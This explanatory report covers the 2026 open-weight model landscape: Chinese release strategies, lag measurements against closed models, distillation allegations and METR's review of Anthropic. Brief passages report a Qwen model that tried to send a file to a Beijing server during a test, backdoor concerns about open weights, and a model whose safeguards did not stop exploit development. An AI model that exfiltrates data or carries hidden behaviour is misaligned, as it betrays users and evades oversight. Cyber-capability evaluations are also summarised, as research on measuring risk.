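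Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026, was an exception. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes it as the first Max model with downloadable weights, although the downloadable version handles only text and can't take a full million tokens. Before Alibaba released the weights, outsiders knew little about the model's design. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which compares attention designs, takes K3's layout from its configuration file but lists the layout of a 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, evidently Qwen3.8-Max, as undisclosed. At the launch, SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026) noted that Alibaba had not yet shared a detailed overview of the architecture. Documentation from the cloud company Vultr now lists 92 layers, a hidden dimension of 8,192 and 512 experts.

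Alibaba went back to withholding weights with Qwen4-Max. A Korean summary of the launch post, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), reports that Alibaba redesigned the attention, residual connections and embedding. Alibaba plans to release smaller Qwen4 models but did not mention Max's weights.

| Model | Announced | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights | Public account of the architecture |
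|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | over 1 trillion | – | closed | same design as the open Qwen3 models |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | open | technical report and released files |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | open, text only | outline at launch, then released files |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | closed | parameter counts and three redesigned parts |

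Outsiders may be able to guess more about Qwen4-Max from a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Vultr describes it as having a new sparse attention and 51 billion parameters of embeddings for short sequences of tokens. Attention and embeddings are two of the three parts that Alibaba redesigned for Qwen4-Max. Alibaba first tried Qwen3.5's attention in a side model, so Flash-Next may have been a similar trial for Qwen4. If Alibaba releases the smaller Qwen4 models, outsiders should be able to check whether it was.

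### Running a model on other companies' chips

Moonshot says in the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) that it released K3's weights to help research and speed up the "deployment and adoption of frontier intelligence". Outside analysts consider a shortage of chips more important. On 19 July, three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers. It said requests were nearing the limits of its computing clusters, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026).

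Once the weights are public, other companies with spare chips can serve the model too. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that this would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others had invested in. Moonshot had already promised the weights when it ran short of compute, so the shortage did not prompt the decision, though the company may have expected it.

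DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of the computing power of the United States, and that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites these remarks to argue that open weights make up for some of the gap, partly because Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a published model. This is Cheung and Wang's inference, since Liang described the shortage in those remarks but did not give it as DeepSeek's reason for publishing.

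Few companies can host a model as large as K3. At four bits per parameter, the weights are about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running them on at least 64 linked chips. Lambert points out that the licence requires companies that sell access to K3 to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once they pass a $20 million threshold. Moonshot can therefore earn money from K3 when it runs on other companies' machines.

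Alibaba needs this arrangement less because it is a large cloud provider with its own data centres. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, considers this the most likely reason it kept the strongest Qwen3.6 model closed. But Alibaba had the same data centres when it released Qwen3.8-Max. Webster notes that it then followed Moonshot in seeking a share of other hosts' revenue.

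### Customers abroad, reputation and price

Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, has spoken frankly about the commercial motive for publishing models. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but the company's leaders changed their minds because of DeepSeek's release of R1. In an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang, Li said that a company could become famous by releasing a model openly and still earn money from its API. He added that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API".

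Moonshot's overseas revenue overtook its domestic revenue in February 2026, and over 70% of new users after K3's launch came from outside China, according to *Moonshot AI*, Sacra's profile for investors. These figures don't separate the effect of the open weights from that of a strong new product. Usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, suggests broader demand for open-weight models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models there in August were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those.

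Openness may also help with recruitment. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang said that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that a closed model's lead would be temporary anyway. Webster thinks DeepSeek's fame showed other Chinese start-ups that an open release could attract investment and talent. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* recounts a conversation in May 2026 in which Moonshot technicians told a visitor that the research team favoured openness because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. These statements show that companies believe in the benefit, but they don't measure its size.

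The idea that Chinese companies publish to undercut American prices fits R1 better than K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts R1's low price with that of K3, which Moonshot did not sell as a cheap substitute. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens. The closed Qwen4-Max costs $4.50, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). A company can charge low prices without publishing anything. Open weights put a different kind of pressure on rivals, because other hosts can compete to serve the same model.

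### Encouragement from the state

On 17 July, the day after K3's launch, Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted K3 the next day. Cheung and Wang see strategic reasons for this support: Chinese models spread Chinese technical standards abroad, and government and military users in China can run them offline without depending on a foreign supplier.

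The support does not amount to an instruction to publish. Xi's phrase dates from 2017 and covers research, software and data as well as models. The Strategist cites a statement by the conference's chair that governments should respect companies' own choices on intellectual property. It also suggests that Xi's speech probably led Alibaba to announce, two days later, that it would open Qwen3.8. The timing is consistent with this, but Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights before Xi spoke, and Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed four months after the speech.

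### Why developers might stop

Revenue is the simplest reason to withhold weights. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full and managers cared more about income from the API. Digital Today quoted a post in which Chujie Zheng, a Qwen researcher, said that building the best flagship came first and that releasing smaller, less competitive models was not urgent.

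A stock-market listing could increase the pressure on a developer to earn more. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) reported that Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong within six months. But listed companies can still publish their models. Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and has since released the weights of GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 has a permissive licence, but GLM-5.3's is stricter and, according to Lambert, requires a security review above a threshold of $10 billion. Such conditions restrict commercial use but don't prevent anyone from studying the architecture.

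Misuse is harder to control once a model's weights are published, because the developer can't recall them. A joint American and British government analysis, cited by Webster, rated recent Chinese models well below the best American ones at hacking, but found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Alibaba removed data meant to improve attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training, but did not cite misuse as its reason for withholding the weights.

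The Chinese government could also impose limits. In July Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting the most advanced models. At a court roundtable in May, the law professor Chen Bing had proposed leaving basic models open, requiring security reviews and export controls for frontier models, and generally keeping the most sensitive technology closed. None of this is law. Webster expects officials to act only if they see a risk that outweighs the benefits and that they can't reduce in other ways. He adds that because American labs are ahead, China can wait for them to run into new dangers first.

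Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie argued against such limits in an internal memo that summer. He wrote that safety comes from broad participation and oversight, not from technological barriers, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*. Tang had a commercial interest in the argument, since the restrictions under discussion could have covered his company's models. A year earlier he had written in the *People's Daily* that China's AI industry needed open and closed models as "two legs".

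### The American debate in summer 2026

K3's launch revived proposals in Washington to ban Chinese models. Senator Tom Cotton warned in a letter that Chinese open-weight models might contain backdoors and that audits offered only limited assurance. Even with the weights, outsiders can't find every behaviour a developer may have trained into a model. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test.

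The technology industry split over the proposals. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing". Fortune (2026) interpreted this as opposition to a ban. The next day, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter against "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observed that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia benefits from open models because many of the companies that run them buy its chips.

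Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that the company opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on a model's capabilities and risk of misuse, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Such controls could apply to the most capable American open-weight models as well as Chinese ones.

In September, Mozilla reported that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The government also had no legal mechanism ready for a ban. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. A future ban on using Chinese models would leave existing papers and files available to researchers elsewhere, but it would remove one of the main reasons Li gave for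 publishing.

### American and other alternatives

Several American companies also release open-weight models. These include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron models and Inkling, which the start-up Thinking Machines released the day before Moonshot announced K3. Meta has released Muse Spark Open under a licence that, like K3's, sets a $20 million threshold for companies that sell access. A model's value for studying architecture depends on how close it is to the frontier and whether it contains anything new, not on which country it comes from.

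Models from outside China still borrow heavily from Chinese ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, states that three of them use the depth, width and attention-head configuration of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The two largest in the family follow DeepSeek's division into routed and shared experts. The developers also added three components of their own. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), South Korea's state-backed A.X K2 uses DeepSeek's latent attention, and its developers chose the number of attention heads partly on the basis of Moonshot's findings. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, and the largest model in the K2-Horizon report has 375 billion, about one-eighth of K3's total. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, such projects would still document their designs, but they would have fewer ideas to borrow from large models.

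### How dependable the supply is

In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert predicts that the supply of open models will weaken because Chinese developers will have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of 2026. He expects the effects to reach their models three to nine months later, and American open models to regain ground slowly from early 2027. He thinks bans on open models can't work, because another country would eventually train and release a model of the same strength.

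The evidence since then is mixed. Sacra puts Moonshot's annualised revenue at $200 million in April and $300 million in June, before K3, and values the company at $50 billion, which does not suggest trouble with funding. But DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output tokens in August. It may have needed the money, or had more customers than its chips could serve.

Others are more optimistic than Lambert. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, argues that open models have already caught up on capability and price. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks openness is too politically useful for the Chinese Communist Party to abandon. The Strategist expects Chinese companies to keep releasing many models but become less willing to publish one of unprecedented power.

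A mixture of open and closed releases seems most likely, since Alibaba already works this way. It opened its flagship in August and kept the next one closed in November, so one open release is a poor guide to the next. Developers will probably continue to publish new designs in smaller open models, sometimes before releasing the flagship that uses them. The supply of very large open models is less secure, because K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from just three companies, and one of them, Alibaba, has already withheld its next flagship. If the other two did the same, outsiders would have to judge ever larger closed models against open ones from 2026.

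## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the measured lag behind closed models

Anyone with API access can test what a closed model does, even though outsiders can only guess at its size. Capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it, can therefore be measured using only test scores and release dates. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, at either 64 or 93 days. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

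### Lag at release and lag today

Old tests become too easy for new models, so comparing models across years requires a common scale. Raschka uses the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which estimates it with item response theory. In its standard form, this method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

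chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* determines how sharply the task separates weak models from strong ones. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties together puts models on one scale even if they were never given the same test, as long as other models were given both tests.

Raschka measures the lag for each open-weight release from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score to the day the weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score on 1 September, 64 days earlier. By 3 December, 93 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached it, no open-weight model had scored higher than K3.1 Pro.

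| Open-weight model | Weights public | Closed model it matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | GPT-4o | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1-preview | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

Raschka names the closed model only for the last two. For the other three, counting the lag back from the release of the weights gives the dates OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5.5. The strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December because its weights were only two days old.

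Lag at release measures how quickly an open developer caught up, while lag today measures how old the capabilities of the best downloadable model are. Lag today grows by one day every day until a better open model appears, whatever closed labs release in the meantime. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on 3 December with a score of 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro, but the lag would still have been 93 days if Anthropic had released nothing after Fable 5.1.

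The 93-day and 64-day figures are easy to confuse. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro reached the closed model's level "within 93 days", but it took 64.

The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro as a service since October, and counting from then would give a lag of 60 days or less. In mid-August, Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but by October it was an open-weight model. The date the weights were released is the right one for people who want to run or study a model, but the earlier date better shows how fast its developer is catching up.

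An open model's score also usually falls between those of two closed models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the lag comes out too short when measured against the higher-scoring closed model and too long when measured against the lower-scoring one. Raschka's rule uses the higher-scoring model, so his figures are probably slightly low. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to the open and closed models and measure the distance between the lines, although this can hide a sudden change of pace.

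### Why other measures give longer lags

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months over the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It used its Capabilities Index (ECI), which, like the Progress Index, combines many benchmarks into one scale by the method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and calculated how much earlier closed models had reached the same level. The average therefore includes the weeks between open releases, so it is closer to lag today than to lag at release.

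The rule for what counts as the same level is lenient. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of them. At that threshold, the tests did not clearly separate the two models. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months. The choice of rule matters this much because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, for example, has an estimated score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3.

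Lags in cybersecurity are mostly longer than four months. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind. Two government institutes also run their own tests: the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Their results vary even for a single model:

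| Open-weight model | Test | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AISI, simulated network attack | more than 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | CAISI, all subjects | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attack | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tasks | 4 months |
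| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | 6 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes both kinds of cyber test. Each short task tests a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The simulated attack has 32 steps across a company network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. If a model succeeded at each step 98% of the time and could not retry, it would finish all 32 steps in about half of its attempts. At 95% per step, it would finish in about a fifth. An open model can therefore be close to the frontier on short tasks and well behind on long ones. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has few of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of its plan.

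### Is the lag shrinking?

AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025 to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Epoch AI's figure rose from three months to four, though the three-month figure was an average over nearly three years.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. It concludes that this time halves from one era to the next. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the current era of agents. But the result depends on which model marks the start of an era. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which was released within weeks of Opus 4.5. The method also measures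 the time taken to match a fixed model, not how far open models trail the newest closed ones.

Raschka also disagrees with Cloutier and colleagues about R1. By Raschka's measure, R1 matched o1-preview when R1 was released, 130 days after o1-preview. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was still 12 points behind, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025. The lag is four months by the first measure and eight and a half by the second, so a change of a month or two in the average lag is too small to establish a trend.

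### Benchmark tuning

A developer can raise a model's score on a public test without making it equally better at real work. The test questions may be in the training data, or the developer may train the model on very similar tasks. Private tests are harder to prepare for because their owners don't publish the questions.

Results from 17 benchmarks in 2026 fit this explanation. Open models reached a given score roughly four to six months after closed models on the nine public benchmarks, and roughly eight to ten months after them on the eight private ones. Both figures come from about 110 comparisons of when the first closed model and the first open model crossed the same score threshold. On both types of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

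Other causes may account for part of the difference. Owners of private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and a host's software errors can lower a model's scores. Some private tests were also not fully private, and closed labs had more opportunity to see them. Both problems would exaggerate the lag on private tests. In the other direction, closed developers also tune their models to public tests, so the comparison measures only how much more open developers do so.

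CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers to avoid the hosting problem, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language.

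| Coding test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

The two tests differ in difficulty, so it helps to compare odds, the ratio of success to failure. Opus 4.8's odds were 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, which is no sign that GLM-5.2 was tuned to the public one. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times GLM-5.2's on the private one. But the private test may suit GPT-5.5, so the evidence against Z.ai is weaker than its overconfident claim suggests.

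Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public test of finding known security flaws. On Epoch AI's broader cyber index, however, it was more than half a year behind. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues selected, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it.

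### Training on closed models' outputs

Open developers could also shorten the lag by distillation, training a model on a stronger one's outputs. On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes the post. According to the German broadcaster DW, Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal system for distilling American models and switched between methods of accessing them to avoid detection.

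The accusation followed earlier ones. In February, Anthropic had linked Moonshot to more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude made through hundreds of fake accounts. In April, Kratsios had issued a memorandum on "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the memorandum as a pretext for new technology controls.

Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and called distillation common in both countries. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, though it named none in the passages DW quotes. The White House does not object to distillation as such. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Kratsios has praised its "legitimate" use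 to make smaller models. He objects to copying a rival's model covertly.

Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026) for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* pointed out that the government had published no evidence, and some cited K3's technical innovations. The lack of evidence seriously weakens the accusation. The innovations are a weak defence, because a developer can use another model's outputs to teach its own model how to answer, but can learn almost nothing from them about the layers that produced them. Moonshot could have designed K3's attention mechanism itself and still trained the finished network on Claude's answers.

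By Raschka's figures, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's outputs could have affected only the last part of K3's training. The exchanges that Anthropic reported in February must have involved older Claude models. Even so, 3.4 million exchanges could matter, since DeepSeek turned six small open models into capable reasoners with only 800,000 examples.

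The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers indirect evidence that K3 was trained on Claude's outputs. AISI and CAISI tested K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would have few examples of this skill to learn from. The Decoder suggests that this would explain why K3 is strong in general but weak at hacking. But K3 could show the same pattern if its developer had put little effort into training it to hack. CAISI warns that its estimate of K3's cyber ability is unusually uncertain because it rests on this one test of 41 tasks.

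Published weights can't settle the dispute. The best evidence would be Anthropic's access logs and Moonshot's training data, and neither company has released them. The answer matters for forecasting the lag. If open developers depend on closed models' outputs, closed labs could lengthen the lag by blocking access or keeping their best models to themselves, but these measures would have little effect if open developers are mostly making their own discoveries.

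### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A lag measures time, and how much capability it represents depends on how fast models are improving. METR measures capability by task length: the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. If the task length of closed models doubles every *D* months and open models are *L* months behind, closed models can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

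2^(L / D)

Mozilla estimated from METR's data that the lag was 4.4 months and that task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, which implies that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. In November 2026, METR reported a shorter doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the same lag implies tasks about 2.3 times as long.

| Lag | Doubling time | Ratio of task lengths |
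|---|---|---|
| 4.4 months | 5.5 months | 1.7 |
| 4.4 months | 3.6 months | 2.3 |
| 93 days (K3.1 Pro on 3 December) | 3.6 months | 1.8 |
| 8 to 10 months (private benchmarks) | 3.6 months | 4.7 to 6.9 |

The last two rows assume that lags measured on other tests also apply to task length, which nobody has shown. If they do, K3.1 Pro's three-month lag in late 2026 is about as large a gap in task length as Mozilla's 4.4-month lag was at the earlier pace. Open developers would have to keep shortening the lag to stay the same relative distance behind.

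The gap in hours between the tasks that closed and open models can handle grows even if both improve at the same pace. Suppose the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks and the best open model, behind by a factor of 1.74, can handle 6.9-hour tasks. The gap is about 5 hours. After both figures double, to 24 and 13.8 hours, the gap is about 10 hours, although the lag and the ratio haven't changed.

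Lyptus Research estimated that open models lag closed models by 5.7 months in cybersecurity, and that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles in the same period, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Closed models could therefore handle hacking tasks twice as long as those open models could handle.

Epoch AI's index gives a second estimate of the gap. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points in early 2026. Epoch AI calculated that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 8 points correspond to about seven months of progress. That is longer than Epoch AI's own average lag of four months, but close to its stricter estimate of six. When the index was new, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's task length, according to Epoch AI. At that rate,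 8 points would be a factor of 2^(8/5), or about 3, in task length. This is well above Mozilla's 1.74, which is based on a lag of only 4.4 months.

Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open models can complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates had continued, open models would have caught up in about 11 months. But METR's newer doubling time for the leading public models is 3.6 months, slightly shorter than Mozilla's for open models, so the gap may have stopped closing. METR and Mozilla used different sets of tasks, and Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction.

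### What architectural knowledge adds

Scores and dates show when an open model reached a given level, but not how much computation that took or how cheap the capability could become. The architecture helps answer both questions.

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress, the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance, by comparing older and newer models whose training compute is known. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen-7B scored about the same in September 2023 as the older Falcon-40B, from the United Arab Emirates, but used 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute instead of 2.4 × 10²³. Both compute figures come from published parameter and token counts. A single pair proves little because the scores are uncertain, but researchers can estimate the rate of progress from many pairs.

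Distillation complicates this calculation. If a model was trained on a stronger model's outputs, its training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model. Part of the apparent algorithmic progress would then be capability transferred from another developer.

Kimi K3's architecture also helps us estimate its serving cost. The model has 104 billion active parameters and needs at least two operations per parameter for each output token, so a million output tokens require at least 2.1 × 10¹⁷ operations. An H100 running at half its peak speed would need about seven minutes, which costs 23 cents at $2 per chip-hour. This is a minimum because it leaves out attention over long texts and the time that chips spend reading weights from memory or waiting for work. Moonshot charges $15 for the same number of tokens, so there may be considerable room for prices to fall if hosts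 compete or the software improves.

Prices alone are a poor guide to the cost of running a model. AISI estimated that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a factor of 39. Active parameters can't explain the difference, since V4-Pro uses 49 billion for each token and GLM-5, the base of the GLM-5 series, uses 40 billion. V4-Pro's small KV cache may explain part of it, because an agent repeatedly reads the same long text, but the rest must come from how the two companies set their prices.

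*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. To isolate algorithmic progress, the study used only open models, which many hosts can sell at close to cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. It estimated that algorithmic progress contributed a factor of about three each year.

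### Forecasting when a capability becomes widespread

Most open releases in Raschka's comparison came two to six months after the closed model they matched. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. If both patterns hold, a rough forecast is that a capability that first appears in a closed model in December 2026 will appear in open-weight models between February and June 2027 and run on home computers by the end of that year.

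The architecture shows why the last step takes longer. K3 is so large that few people could run it when its weights came out. Mozilla found that the best model for a single server was 10 points below the top score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and the best model for a single chip was 23 points below. A forecaster who knows a model's total parameter count can work out which hardware it fits on now and how much smaller it would have to become to fit on a cheaper machine. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* tracks the next stage, the price of output from models above a given Progress Index score.

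Security planners also need this kind of forecast. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. But an open model can be dangerous even if it is far behind. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

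### Why the method fails for closed models

Forecasters lack most of the inputs for a closed model. Combining Li's interval for GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share of active parameters gave a range of 46 to 460 billion active parameters. The minimum-cost calculation used for K3 puts that at 10 cents to $1 per million output tokens, and even this range depends on an assumed design. OpenAI charges $30, but outsiders can't tell how far the price could fall without a better estimate of its costs.

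Training compute is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's May data has no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score three months later with 4.0 × 10²⁴, about one-eighth as much. Algorithms don't normally improve eightfold in three months. DeepSeek may have been more efficient, it may have benefited more from tuning or distillation, or the estimate for Claude may be wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell these explanations apart without the company's parameter and token counts.

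Public lag figures also leave out unreleased models. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and then waited 218 days to release it. For Fable 5, they calculate a delay of 114 days if Anthropic finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February. Counted from that date, Amazon's Ergo would be 289 days behind instead of 175. Open developers also take time to prepare a release, so the gap between finished models may be smaller.

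Delayed releases of closed models can make open models appear to catch up. If a closed lab withholds each new model for two months longer than before, the measured lag shrinks by two months, although no open model has improved and the lab's internal lead is the same. Axios reported that some American labs slowed their releases in 2026 because of security risks. Separating the effect of these delays from real progress by open developers would require the dates and scores of the labs' internal models.

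## METR's access to Anthropic: disclosure to evaluators and regulators instead of the public

In the autumn of 2026 one outside evaluator, METR, saw such dates and scores for a single lab, Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

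### What METR saw

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and took no payment. Anthropic did supply free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received from Anthropic. The list includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute for each, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. It does not mention the models' architecture, but it covers much that no closed lab publishes.

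In mid-October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) described access like an employee's. For this assessment, however, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

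METR also learned the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Using that date instead of the public release date removes the distortion from delayed releases and puts models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the others.

### How METR reached its estimate

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

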